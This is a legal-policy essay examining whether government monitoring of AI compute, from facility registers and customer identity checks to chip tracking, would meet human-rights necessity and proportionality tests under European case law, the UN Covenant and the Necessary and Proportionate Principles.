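# Necessity and Proportionality Tests for Monitoring AI Computing Power

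## Compute monitoring and the human-rights test for surveillance

In AI policy, compute means the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models, which comes from specialised chips in data centres. Compute monitoring is any state-required collection, reporting or inspection of information on who uses compute and for what. Its advocates want governments to learn of dangerous AI projects before they do harm. But it also lets a state see what people and firms do with computers. Courts have long had to decide when, and how closely, a state may watch people through wiretaps and phone records, and compute monitoring raises the same question.

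Human rights lawyers assess surveillance with a test usually known by two of its parts, necessity and proportionality. Treaties and court judgments settle the outline of the test, but few courts or scholars have applied it to compute. Most statements about whether monitoring AI chips would pass are therefore arguments by analogy.

### Why a state can see large training runs

A developer trains a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, after each pass. The unit of this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a large training run takes around 10^26 of them. More compute has reliably produced more capable models, so developers keep buying more. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed case for using compute as a policy tool,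 reports that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023.

The chips in a training run must constantly exchange results, which is slower and less efficient over long distances, so developers put them at one site. Sastry and colleagues describe one cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that drew more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking. They assume that each chip can perform at most 990 trillion operations per second and achieves about 30% of that in practice. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 93 million chip-hours, which would occupy the whole cluster for more than six months. Newer chips are faster, but developers have used the extra speed to train larger models, so frontier training runs still require industrial-scale facilities.

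Large data centres are hard to hide. One can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and its owner needs building permits and a power supply. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class (above 100 megawatts) existed in 2023. The chips also come through a narrow supply chain. As of early 2024, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Data and algorithms have none of these properties, and anyone who obtains a copy can make another.

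From outside, a government can see a data centre's building and power lines. Satellite images do not show what runs inside, and most large data centres do a great deal of computing unrelated to AI. Most AI developers also rent their chips remotely from a compute provider such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, so the building's owner is often not the one training the model. To find out who is training what, a government has to require somebody to disclose it.

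### Six kinds of measure

Governments could demand very different amounts of information. Some examples below come from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

1. *Register of facilities.* Owners of large computing clusters report where the clusters are and how much compute each one holds. The executive order required this.
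2. *Know-your-customer (KYC) rules and compute usage records.* A provider verifies who its customers are and keeps records of their use, such as identity, payment, chip type, chip-hours and times, without the customer's code or data. Providers already count chip-hours in order to send bills.
3. *Training-run reports.* A developer or provider notifies an authority that someone is training, or will train, a model with compute above a set amount.
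4. *Workload classification.* A provider or authority infers from technical signals what kind of job a customer is running, without reading its content. A cluster that serves a finished model to users, for instance, has constant internet traffic, while a cluster in training mostly reads data stored on site.
5. *Content inspection.* An authority gains access to a customer's code, training data, model weights or outputs.
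6. *Tracking of individual chips.* Makers, sellers and resellers report each transfer of an AI chip to a registry, possibly with a physical identifier on the chip, so that an authority can follow it from factory to owner.

The first five are ordered from least to most revealing. Chip tracking doesn't fit neatly on that scale, because a simple sales record reveals less about a customer than a training-run report does. More ambitious designs would add cryptographic hardware to the chip that could log its workloads for inspectors or disable it when a licence lapses. Sastry and colleagues think such remote shutdown may be warranted only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high, since hackers or an abusive government could use it against the chips' owners.

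### The test and its sources

Three legal texts supply the test. The oldest is the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. Article 8 protects private life, home and correspondence. Its second paragraph, as reproduced on the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *European Convention on Human Rights* page, allows a public authority to interfere only "in accordance with the law" and where this is "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several listed aims. These include national security, public safety and the prevention of crime.

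Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy but doesn't specify when interference is allowed. *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2014), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), derives a test from the practice of the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that oversees the Covenant. The Committee considers even lawful interference arbitrary if it is unreasonable, and reasonable interference must be both necessary in the circumstances and proportional to its end. The Committee's *General Comment 16* (1988) extends the right to interference by individuals and companies, which matters when a cloud company collects the data.

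The Charter of Fundamental Rights also applies within the European Union. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Article 8* page notes that the Charter's Article 7 is essentially the same as Article 8 of the Convention. The Charter's own Article 8 adds a separate right to the protection of personal data. Article 52(1), set out on the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 52* page, governs limits on all Charter rights. A limit must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, be necessary, and "genuinely meet objectives of general interest".

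A court first asks whether there is an interference, meaning a state act that limits a protected right and therefore needs justification. OHCHR considers the collection and retention of communications data an interference with privacy, whether or not anyone later looks at the data. Whether compute usage records deserve the same treatment is an open question. If they do, the state bears the burden of proof and has to justify the measure step by step, for example a rule obliging providers to verify every customer who rents more than a certain amount of compute.

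The first requirement is *legality*. The rule must rest on published law clear enough for people to foresee its effect. Secret rules fail this test, and in OHCHR's view, secret judicial interpretations of public rules do too. If a rule fails, the European Court of Human Rights can find a violation without examining anything else, according to the guide to Article 8 published by the Court's registry.

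States usually satisfy the second step, *legitimate aim*, without difficulty. The Court treats it briefly, but the government must still show what aim it pursued. Preventing an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack would presumably count as protecting national security or public safety.

*Adequacy*, which courts also call suitability, means that the measure can achieve its aim. OHCHR asks only for "some chance of achieving that goal". The verification rule would look weak even by that standard if developers could evade it by splitting an order among several providers.

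The *necessity* test compares a measure with its alternatives. If a register of facilities would prevent the harm just as well, the government cannot justify collecting customers' names. The European Court of Human Rights instead describes the requirement as a "pressing social need", and has held that "necessary" is stricter than "useful", "reasonable" or "desirable". It gives national authorities some latitude, called a margin of appreciation, in judging the need, but keeps the final review for itself.

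A measure that passes these tests must also meet the requirement of *proportionality*, which means that its benefit must outweigh the harm it does to rights. OHCHR judges this by "the impact of the measures on the haystack, relative to the harm threatened", so it is not enough for officials to argue, as they often do, that they are looking for only a few needles. Applied to compute, this would mean counting the effect on every customer whom the verification rule covers and who poses no danger.

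The last element is *safeguards*, which include independent authorisation, outside oversight and a remedy for people whose rights the state has violated. OHCHR found that internal controls without independent external monitoring had proved ineffective against unlawful surveillance, and that judges in several countries had in effect rubber-stamped requests. The European Court has developed its own list of minimum safeguards for secret surveillance.

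In practice, the European Court of Human Rights does not follow this sequence strictly. It usually examines adequacy, necessity and proportionality together, under the phrase "necessary in a democratic society", and it often treats safeguards as part of legality. It also takes a different approach to general measures, which are rules that apply to a whole class of cases regardless of individual facts. For these, it looks mainly at the legislature's choices and at how well parliament and the national courts reviewed the need for the rule. A KYC duty on cloud providers would be a general measure. If the Court reasoned by analogy, a duty that a parliament had debated in detail would be easier to defend than one that a ministry had issued by decree.

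### The 13 Principles

Campaigners wrote the most detailed version of the test designed specifically for surveillance. They report in Necessary and Proportionate's *About the Principles* that Privacy International, a British charity, called the first drafting meeting in Brussels in October 2012, and that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, held a second in Brazil that December. More than 40 privacy and security experts took part through the meetings and an online consultation. The co-authors also included Article 19, European Digital Rights and the Association for Progressive Communications. Access Now, another of the groups, recounts in *Surveillance and Human Rights Principles are launched at 24th Session* that the drafters held monthly calls from January to May 2013 and considered about 60 national constitutions.

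Work on the Necessary and Proportionate coalition's *International Principles on the Application of Human Rights to Communications Surveillance* (2013), known as the Principles, began well before Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked its files in June 2013. The leak brought an audience to the text, which is dated 10 July. On 20 September the coalition presented it at the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva, at an event hosted by Austria, Germany, Hungary, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) counted over 260 endorsing organisations from 77 countries at that point. The coalition issued an updated version in May 2014, and by the time of EFF's *Necessary and Proportionate* (2019) more than 400 organisations had endorsed the Principles.

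In brief, the 2013 text requires:

1. Legality: a clear and public law authorises the surveillance, and is subject to periodic review.
2. Legitimate aim: the surveillance serves a predominantly important legal interest and does not discriminate.
3. Necessity: it is the only means to the aim, or the one least likely to infringe human rights.
4. Adequacy: it is appropriate to the specific aim.
5. Proportionality: the decision-maker weighs the benefit against the harm to rights, including how sensitive the information is.
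6. Competent judicial authority: an impartial judicial body, separate from the agency doing the surveillance, decides.
7. Due process: public and lawful procedures govern any interference, and people get a fair hearing.
8. User notification: people learn of the decision in time to appeal, with narrow exceptions.
9. Transparency: states publish at least aggregate figures on their requests.
10. Public oversight: independent bodies monitor the agencies and can see secret material where appropriate.
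11. Integrity of communications and systems: states do not compel companies to build in monitoring capability, to retain data purely for surveillance or to identify their users.
12. Safeguards for international cooperation: where the laws of two states could apply, the more protective one prevails.
13. Safeguards against illegitimate access: the law punishes illegal surveillance, protects whistleblowers and gives victims redress.

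The Principles do not bind any state. The Covenant and the Convention bind the states that have ratified them, a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights binds the state that lost the case, and the Court of Justice of the EU has final authority to interpret the Charter. The United States, home to the largest compute providers, has ratified the Covenant but belongs to neither European system. The coalition says its text explains what existing law requires, and much of it does. But in Necessary and Proportionate's *Global Legal Analysis*, EFF and the free-speech organisation Article 19 acknowledge that international human rights bodies have not formally endorsed every approach it suggests. OHCHR cites the Principles once, in a footnote, among the views of independent experts.

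If Principle 11 were read literally and extended from communications to cloud computing, it would forbid a KYC rule outright, because such a rule makes identification a condition of service. It would also forbid states from forcing chip makers to install monitoring hardware. Article 8(2) of the Convention contains no such prohibition, and treats a duty to identify customers as an interference that a state may try to justify. Because the Principles are a campaign document and not a treaty, they cannot by themselves establish that KYC for compute violates human rights law.

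### The dispute over limits

Researchers who favour compute governance acknowledge that it reduces privacy. Sastry and colleagues, 19 authors including staff of OpenAI and several universities, write that almost every part of a person's life now involves computation, so monitoring it could reveal private and sensitive information. They warn that careless workload monitoring could be disastrous for human rights, and that a regulator's files on frontier AI would be a uniquely attractive target for spies. They disagree among themselves about which measures, if any, are desirable.

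Sastry and colleagues propose five limits on compute governance. Governments should leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone. They should adopt technology that discloses as little as possible, perhaps a single bit confirming that a computation complied with the rules. They should reserve controls for harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards, and review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year. They should also write safeguards such as judicial review and whistleblower protection into statute. The first limit narrows monitoring the most. Data-centre AI chips made up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, and the paper estimated that renting enough compute for a 10^26 FLOP run cost at least $100 million in early 2024, more than it expected any consumer, university lab or start-up to spend.

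Critics doubt that the limits would hold. Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher and co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, and Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, both argued in 2023 that enforcement leads to general surveillance. Sastry and colleagues cite both men on the concentration of power and the dangers to civil liberties, and call such worries reasonable.

They concede several facts that strengthen the objection. As algorithms improve, reaching a given level of ability takes fewer operations each year. Some specialised models already need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, took under 10^23 FLOP. A finished model runs on far fewer chips than its training needed, and researchers stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with a single graphics chip and $200. A state determined to prevent every dangerous use would have to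 watch ever smaller machines, eventually including home computers.

Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still come from the few actors with the most compute, as long as larger runs keep producing better models. How widely governments need to monitor therefore depends on where the danger lies. If it lies mainly in the newest and strongest models, monitoring can stay limited to a few very large customers, even as older abilities come to require less compute. If it lies in a fixed ability, such as helping to design a pathogen, that ability will eventually run on ordinary hardware. In that case, Sastry and colleagues would have governments use large computers to build defences rather than police small ones.

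Whether a government would stop there is a political question that chip statistics cannot settle. The human rights test offers some protection against expansion, because each extension of a monitoring scheme is a new interference that needs its own justification. A court that accepted identity checks on a company renting $100 million of compute could still reject them for a student renting one chip. But earlier programmes give the critics some support. OHCHR found that many national laws let agencies collect data for one purpose and use it for another, and that the practice had grown worse since September 2001.

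## Whether compute usage records are protected information

The first question in the test is whether compute usage records are protected at all, and the answer matters most under the Principles. Before the state looks at what the Principles call protected information, Principle 5 requires it to show a judicial authority a high probability that someone has carried out, or will carry out, a serious crime or a specific threat. A routine report on training runs could hardly meet that standard, since most of the customers in it are not under suspicion. Article 8(2) of the European Convention sets a less strict standard.

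### The definitions

Necessary & Proportionate's *The Principles* (2014), the authoritative version of the text, defines three terms that matter here:

- *Communications surveillance* means monitoring, intercepting, collecting, obtaining, analysing or using certain information, and equally preserving, retaining, interfering with or accessing it, or "similar actions". The information must be of a kind that "includes, reflects, arises from or is about a person's communications", whether past, present or future.
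- *Communications* are "activities, interactions, and transactions transmitted through electronic mediums". Examples include content, the identity of the parties, IP addresses, times and durations, and identifiers of the equipment.
- *Protected information* has the same link to a person's communications, and is also "not readily available and easily accessible to the general public".

Compute monitoring counts as one of the listed actions. A provider that keeps customer records under a legal duty retains information, and an authority that receives them obtains it. Automated collection counts too. EFF and Article 19 explain in the Necessary and Proportionate legal analysis that the drafters chose a broad definition because governments had argued that automated collection was not surveillance. Usage records are also not public. Some developers announce roughly how much compute they used, but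 the public cannot look up a customer's invoices or login history.

The word "communications" is hard to apply to compute usage records. When a customer opens an account, logs in, orders chips and pays, each step is an interaction or transaction sent over a network, so records of it easily fit the definition. Chip-hours fit less well because they measure how long a machine worked, much as a meter measures electricity. They could be said to "arise from" the customer's electronic instruction to start the job, but that reading would also protect the power bill of any factory with remotely operated machines, which the drafters can hardly have intended.

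Some compute usage records fall outside the definition even when it is read generously. The traffic between chips in a cluster has no person at either end, although engineers call it communication. A developer that trains a model in its own data centre places no order with a provider, so a report of its chip-hours describes production rather than anyone's communications.

Under the Principles, pervasive or systematic monitoring can also raise unprotected data to the level of protected information, because it can reveal much more than its parts would separately. EFF and Article 19 likewise ask what information can reveal about a person, "alone or when combined with other information". On that approach, one monthly total of chip-hours could be harmless while an hourly log over three years is not.

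### What providers already hold

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) studied the privacy policies of large and small compute providers and interviewed several of them. They found that providers already collect most of the information a regulator might want, for purposes such as billing, marketing, maintenance and fraud detection.

| Kind of data | Collected today? | What it reveals alone | What it reveals in combination |
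|---|---|---|---|
| Customer: name, address, ID documents, card details, IP addresses, login times, device | Yes | Who the customer is, and roughly where and when they work | Ties all the other data to a person or firm |
| Billing: type and number of chips, hours used | Yes | The size and cost of the job | With the speed of the chip, an estimate of total operations |
| Cluster: power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | How busy the machines are, and which ones work together | With billing data, whether the customer is probably training a model or serving one to users |
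| Node (a single computer): how hard each chip and its memory are working | By some providers | The rhythm of the computation | A sharper guess at the type of job, and possibly details of the customer's data |
| Workload: code, training data, settings | Normally not | The content itself | Everything about the project |

The customer data can go well beyond a name. Heim and colleagues list time zones, language settings and web cookies that describe sites the user visited earlier. The billing data look drier, but Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that a provider can convert chip-hours into total operations. The sum is simple:

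operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds × share of the peak achieved

The result is a ceiling for any single job, since the customer may have split the time among several.

Technical signals can add a good deal. Heim and colleagues cite software that distinguished ten model architectures with 95% accuracy using data about individual machines, and other classifiers that used only power draw. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves under standardised conditions, so accuracy in a commercial data centre may well be lower. An architecture doesn't reveal a project's subject but can hint at it, because some designs are typical of work with images and others of work with text.

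### Why courts stopped treating metadata as harmless

Metadata is information about a communication other than its content, such as who called whom and when. Many legal systems protected it less than content, by analogy with the post, where anyone who handles a letter can read the envelope. The analogy was reasonable in the early 1980s, when the phone company in *Malone v. the United Kingdom* (1984) recorded only the numbers dialled and the length of each call. The European Court of Human Rights nevertheless brought these data within Article 8 in that case, its first on phone metering.

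EFF and Article 19 note that agencies now also seek callers' addresses, card details, phone models and movements. One call to a cancer clinic proves very little, but a series of calls to the clinic, an insurer and a lawyer who writes wills strongly suggests that the caller has cancer, and software can find such a series in seconds. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted that compiling even neutral data can engage the right to private life. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), it also doubted that bulk collection of metadata is necessarily less intrusive than collection of content.

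*Benedik v. Slovenia* (2018) is the closest precedent for customer records, because the police obtained only a name and address. In 2006 Swiss police monitoring a file-sharing network on which users exchanged child abuse images passed one user's IP address to Slovenian police. The address was dynamic, meaning the internet provider assigned a new one for each connection, and only the provider could tell who had used it at a given moment. Without a court order, the Slovenian police asked the provider who the subscriber was, and it gave them the name of the user's father, who held the subscription. The son was convicted and lost in three higher Slovenian courts before the European Court found a violation of Article 8 by six votes to one (Chatzinikolaou 2018, *Case Law, Strasbourg, Benedik v Slovenia*).

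In the judgment, reproduced on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, the Court rejected the Slovenian government's comparison of the request to looking up a number plate. The subscriber data were not public, and the provider had to search stored connection records to find them. Above all, the police already knew what the anonymous user had shared and wanted only to link a name to that activity. The Court therefore treated seemingly "peripheral" information as inseparable from the content. Otherwise, it reasoned, the law would fail to protect data that might expose a person's interests, beliefs and intimate lifestyle. The dissenting judge, Vehabović (2018), in *Case of Benedik v. Slovenia*, objected that the police had received only the father's name and address, not traffic data.

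The Court based its decision on private life and found it unnecessary to decide whether the police had also interfered with correspondence. A European court could do the same with compute, without deciding whether a chip-hour is a communication. But the Court also gave weight to the user's anonymity, and noted that no website could identify him through an account. This weakens the analogy, because a cloud customer has an account and has usually told the provider who they are.

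The Court has also been more lenient where a state collects little more than identity data. German law required phone companies to store the names and addresses of people who bought prepaid SIM cards. The European Court of Human Rights' *Requirement to collect data to identify users of pre-paid SIM cards* (2020) reports that in *Breyer v. Germany* the Court found no violation, again by six votes to one, and called the interference limited. One reason was that the stored data contained nothing highly personal, according to *Breyer vs. Saksamaa* in the Estonian human rights guide Inimõiguste giid. Judge Ranzoni dissented, arguing that the case was comparable to *Benedik* because a name makes it possible to attribute every call and message to a person, according to the European Digital Rights network (EDRi).

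No court has yet applied either judgment to compute. A bare list of verified cloud customers resembles the SIM-card register. If an authority combines that list with usage logs to find out who ran a particular job, the situation is much closer to *Benedik*.

### Three customers

Suppose a lone researcher rents eight chips for two weeks to train a model on medical scans. The bill shows 2,688 chip-hours. At the chip speed and efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assume, that is about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, some 35,000 times less than a run of 10^26 FLOP. Because the researcher is identifiable, the usage records reveal personal information about her: where she logged in, which evenings she worked and what she could afford. They do not identify any patient or disease, and only content inspection would expose the scans. The Court has already held that personal information about telephone, email and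 internet use falls within Article 8, so it would probably find an interference here too, though a modest one.

A newspaper's usage records can be far more dangerous. Suppose a newspaper obtains a terabyte of leaked government files and rents 64 chips for a weekend to run a language model over them. The usage records would show that a customer who seldom rents chips suddenly needed many, and who logged in and from where, though they would contain none of the files' text. Heim and colleagues note that providers also meter data flowing in and out, so the records would include the size of the upload. An agency that knows what was leaked, and when, could search for a customer whose records fit. In *Benedik*, too, the authority had the content and lacked only the name. The inference is weaker if the newspaper rents chips every day, because the weekend stands out less. The Principles treat surveillance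 as a serious infringement when it will probably reveal protected information that may put a person at risk of investigation. The reporters face that risk, and their source faces it even more.

The third customer is an AI laboratory that uses 20,000 chips for three months. This comes to about 43 million chip-hours and, on the same assumptions, 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. An official could learn from the records that the company is probably training a large model and when it is likely to finish. This information would be valuable to competitors, but it reveals almost nothing about anyone's private life. Whether a company can claim the right is a separate legal question. The only personal data are the engineers' individual logins, which a training-run report can leave out.

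In these examples, the sensitivity of a record depends mostly on whether the customer is a person or a large organisation and on what else the authority already knows, and it does not rise with the amount of compute.

### Lu's line between metrics and judgements

In *Compute Monitoring* (*Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, 2025), Lisa Lu, then a law student at Stanford, sorts the information by type instead of by customer. She would let governments require objective usage metrics and transactional data, including the processing power used, the length of a training run, and the customer's name, IP address and payment details. She objects to rules that make providers give subjective assessments of a model or give access to customers' content.

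Lu's main example is a rule the US Department of Commerce drafted in January 2024, which would have required providers to report foreign customers who trained large models with capabilities that could aid malicious cyber activity. A provider can count chip-hours without looking at anything private, but to judge what a model might do, it would have to guess or examine the model and its training data. Many customers encrypt both, often with keys the provider does not hold. Lu concedes that her limit would give regulators less information and so let them do less. The quantities that are easiest to measure may not be the best indicators of danger.

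Workload classification falls between a metric and an assessment because its inputs are measurements but its output is an estimate that can be wrong. A finding that a cluster is training a model is fairly close to a metric, while a finding that the model could write malware is plainly an assessment.

Lu's distinction works well as a limit on what a state may make providers find out. It is less useful for deciding which records need protection, because it treats all three customers alike. The newspaper's name, IP addresses and chip-hours are objective data, but they could expose its source. Under *Benedik*, the right to private life in European law covers some of the data that Lu's distinction would let a state require.

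### The comparison with industrial reporting

Supporters of compute monitoring can reply that these concerns exaggerate the importance of a few business records. Factories report their energy use and chemical plants declare hazardous stocks, and hardly anyone calls that surveillance. Heim and colleagues mention an EU rule that already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy performance, including the volume of data they store and process. Egan and Heim argue that control through the cloud "does not require privacy trade-offs", because providers already have the usage information.

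That last argument is not enough, because the internet provider in *Benedik* also had the data already, and the violation lay in how the police obtained them. The European Court of Human Rights took the same approach to bank records in *Case of Ferrieri and Bonassisa v. Italy* (2026). Italian tax officials had demanded account details and transaction histories, and the Court found a breach of Article 8 because the law gave the officials unfettered discretion. Tax Justice Network's *The European Court of Human Rights has upheld the weaponisation of privacy* (2026) objects that the officials had not asked for medical records, private messages or photos. This is a fair point about how intrusive the demand was, but the Court did not accept that ordinary financial records fall outside the right. Requiring a company to keep records for the state's purposes goes further than using records it already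 keeps for billing. In *Škoberne v. Slovenia* (2024), summarised in ECHR Case Law's *Systematic and indiscriminate retention of telecommunications data*, the Court unanimously found a violation in a case that relied on data kept under such a requirement.

The industrial comparison fits the laboratory, whose training run is a large physical process at a known site. A report can give the company, the place and the quantity without describing any individual. The comparison fits the researcher badly, because her records are about a person. It fails for the newspaper, because an energy report covers a whole facility and does not show what each customer did there. The US draft rule of 2024 went well beyond laboratories and would also have required providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however little compute they rented.

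## Whether firms and foreign customers can claim these rights

Most customers who rent thousands of chips are companies, and many are outside the country whose government wants their records. Either fact can defeat a privacy claim before a court considers proportionality, because the government can object that a company has no private life or that a state has no duty to respect the privacy of foreigners abroad. European courts have mostly rejected both objections. However, the UN Covenant does not protect companies, and the United States denies that the Covenant protects anyone outside US territory.

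### Companies

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 31* (2004), on states' obligations under the Covenant, says that "the beneficiaries of the rights recognized by the Covenant are individuals". Only individuals can complain to the Committee, though the same passage leaves them free to argue that an act against a company violated their own rights. An AI laboratory could not complain to the Committee about a duty to report its training runs, but an engineer might be able to if the report exposed where and when she worked.

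The American Convention on Human Rights, which binds most of Latin America, defines a person as "every human being". In Advisory Opinion OC-22/16 (2016), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights concluded that companies cannot claim rights under the Convention, but it made exceptions for indigenous and tribal communities and for trade unions. Shareholders and staff can still bring a case if they exercised a right of their own through the company and can prove the link.

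Under the European Convention, companies can apply to the Court in their own name. Jäderblom (2013), in *Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judge Jäderblom*, recalls that Article 8 originally seemed to protect only natural persons, and that the change began with people who complained about intrusions at work. One of them was the Freiburg lawyer in *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992). Police had searched his office to identify the author of an insulting letter to a judge, and went through cabinets of client files without finding anything. The German government argued that Article 8 did not cover professional life. The Court disagreed, since people form many of their relationships at work, and it extended the word "home" to the office. But it added that a state's power to interfere "might well be more far-reaching" for business premises.

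*Société Colas Est v. France* (2002) extended this protection to companies themselves. In 1985, French competition inspectors who suspected bid-rigging raided 56 construction firms on one day and took several thousand documents. The Court found a violation because the law let the inspectors alone decide how many raids to carry out and on what scale, without a judge's warrant.

*Bernh Larsen Holding AS and Others v. Norway* (2013) is closer to cloud computing because it concerned a shared server. According to the European Court of Human Rights' own summary, the three applicant companies used the server together with two others, and in March 2004 the tax authorities asked one of the companies for a copy of everything on it. The judgment, available on BAILII, describes the eventual demand as one for a backup copy that officials could inspect at the tax office.

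The companies lost by five votes to two. The Court accepted that the demand interfered with their "home" and "correspondence". But the companies had received notice and could appeal, the tape stayed sealed in the meantime, and the tax office had to destroy its copy after the audit. The Court also allowed Norway more latitude because the measure targeted companies. According to a Council of Europe list of cases, the Court took into account the companies' interest in protecting the privacy of the people who worked for them, although no employee had complained. The two dissenting judges, whose opinion Lexploria reproduces, gave that interest much more weight. They thought the law authorising the demand had to be especially precise because the tape held private emails of a wide group of people.

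The result may worry customers of cloud providers, because an audit of one company exposed the files of four others. The Court partly blamed the companies for mixing their archives on the server. Commercial providers separate their customers' data in software, so a provider could more easily insist that an authority take only one customer's records.

These judgments do not settle whether a company's compute usage records are protected. *Benedik*, the case about the subscriber behind an IP address, rested on the right to private life. In a 2007 case that a Bulgarian association brought against secret surveillance, the Court doubted that an organisation has a private life and relied on "correspondence" instead. A company that objects to the disclosure of its records would therefore have to show that they amount to correspondence, a question *Benedik* left undecided. This would be easier to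 show for login records than for chip-hours, as it is under the Principles' definition of communications.

The Court of Justice of the EU has been stricter with companies that claim data protection. *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010) concerned an EU rule that required governments to publish the name of everyone who received farm subsidies and the amount they received. The Court held that a legal person can rely on Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter against such publication only if its official name identifies a natural person, as the Schecke partnership's name did. It struck down the rule for individuals but upheld it for legal persons, which already have to publish more about themselves. On this approach, a cloud account in the name of "Anna Berg Consulting" could be protected while one in the name of "Northern Compute Ltd" would not be, even if the same person ran both.

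Companies have other arguments in EU law. In *État luxembourgeois v B* (2020), the Court of Justice treated protection against arbitrary or disproportionate intervention in private activities as a general principle that companies can invoke. It also held that a company ordered to hand over information about someone else must be able to challenge the order in court. A compute provider could challenge such an order even if its customer could not.

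### What the wider latitude allows

States have more latitude when they act against businesses, so a court examines their reasons less closely. Such measures still need a legal basis and safeguards, as the ruling against France in *Colas Est* shows. The European Court of Human Rights would probably accept a duty on laboratories to report training runs, because the duty falls on companies used to audits. A power for inspectors to copy model weights and internal messages whenever the agency saw fit would resemble the raids in *Colas Est*.

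States also have less latitude when the company is one person's business or a news publisher. The usage records of someone who works alone show her working hours, whatever legal form her business takes. A newspaper that rents chips to search leaked files has stronger protection under Article 10 of the Convention, on freedom of expression, which publishing companies regularly rely on. In *Sanoma Uitgevers v. the Netherlands* (2010), police had compelled a magazine publisher to hand over photographs that could identify people to whom it had promised anonymity. The Grand Chamber unanimously found a violation because Dutch law did not require an independent body to review the order beforehand. A monitoring rule that treated all corporate customers alike would not account for these stronger protections.

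### Foreigners outside the territory

Under a human rights treaty, a state has obligations to people within its jurisdiction, which usually means its territory. In cloud computing, the monitoring authority, the server and the customer can each be in a different country.

Foreign organisations have won such cases in Strasbourg. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and ARTICLE 19's *Necessary & Proportionate* (2014) cites *Bosphorus v. Ireland*, in which Ireland brought a Turkish airline within its jurisdiction by impounding a plane in Dublin. In *Liberty v. the United Kingdom* (2008), two Irish organisations complained about a British facility that could monitor 10,000 conversations at once between Ireland and the rest of Europe, and the Court found that Britain had violated their privacy. But Britain had not disputed jurisdiction, so the Court did not have to explain why Britain had it.

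The European Court of Human Rights explained its reasoning in *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023). Joshua Wieder lived in Florida and Claudio Guarnieri, an Italian security researcher, lived in Berlin. Both suspected that British intelligence had intercepted their communications in bulk. The British tribunal for such complaints refused to examine theirs because it held that Britain owed no duty under Article 8 to people outside the country. The European Court unanimously found a violation. It reasoned that the interference happens where the state intercepts, searches and uses the communications, which in this case was Britain. Similarly, a police search of a house takes place where the house is, even if its owner is abroad.

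The German Federal Constitutional Court had gone further in May 2020. Journalists, most of them foreigners working abroad, had challenged a law that let Germany's foreign intelligence service monitor communications between foreigners in other countries. The Court held that the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, binds German authorities wherever they act, and that the secrecy of telecommunications protects foreigners abroad too. This reasoning applies wherever the equipment is located. But the Basic Law extends fundamental rights only to "domestic" legal persons, which the Court reads to include those from other EU states. So a Chinese researcher in Shanghai could rely on the 2020 judgment, but her Chinese employer generally could not.

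The United States reads the Covenant more narrowly. Article 2 obliges each state to respect the rights of individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". Since 1995 the US government has maintained that both conditions must hold and that the treaty therefore protects nobody abroad. The Human Rights Committee considers either condition sufficient. In its view, as summarised in the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Human Rights Committee General Comment No. 31*, the duty extends to people within the power or effective control of a state's forces outside its territory.

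The literal text supports the American reading, and US negotiators asked for the reference to territory in 1950. But this reading would, oddly, let a state do to people abroad what the treaty forbids at home. Harold Koh, then the State Department's chief lawyer, concluded in an internal 2010 memo that it was not the best reading, but the government kept it. The Committee cannot compel the United States to change its position, and the United States has never accepted the Committee's procedure for individual complaints.

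For compute, the outcome depends largely on who demands the records. If a Dutch authority obtains them from a data centre near Amsterdam, a customer in Brazil can probably rely on *Wieder*, because the collection happens in the Netherlands. If a US agency obtains a German customer's records from a server in Virginia, the Committee could apply the same reasoning, but the US government would answer that the customer is not on its territory. Malaysia and Singapore have not ratified the Covenant, so a customer whose records are held in a data centre there is left with national law.

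In its 2014 report, OHCHR also considered states that claim power over data by regulating the private company that physically controls it. In OHCHR's view, such a state must extend human rights protection to the people affected, wherever they are. No court has yet applied this view to chips, but the United States now regulates data centres abroad through the chips inside them.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

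Until recently, US export law did not cover renting chips. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. It confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in another country. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies.

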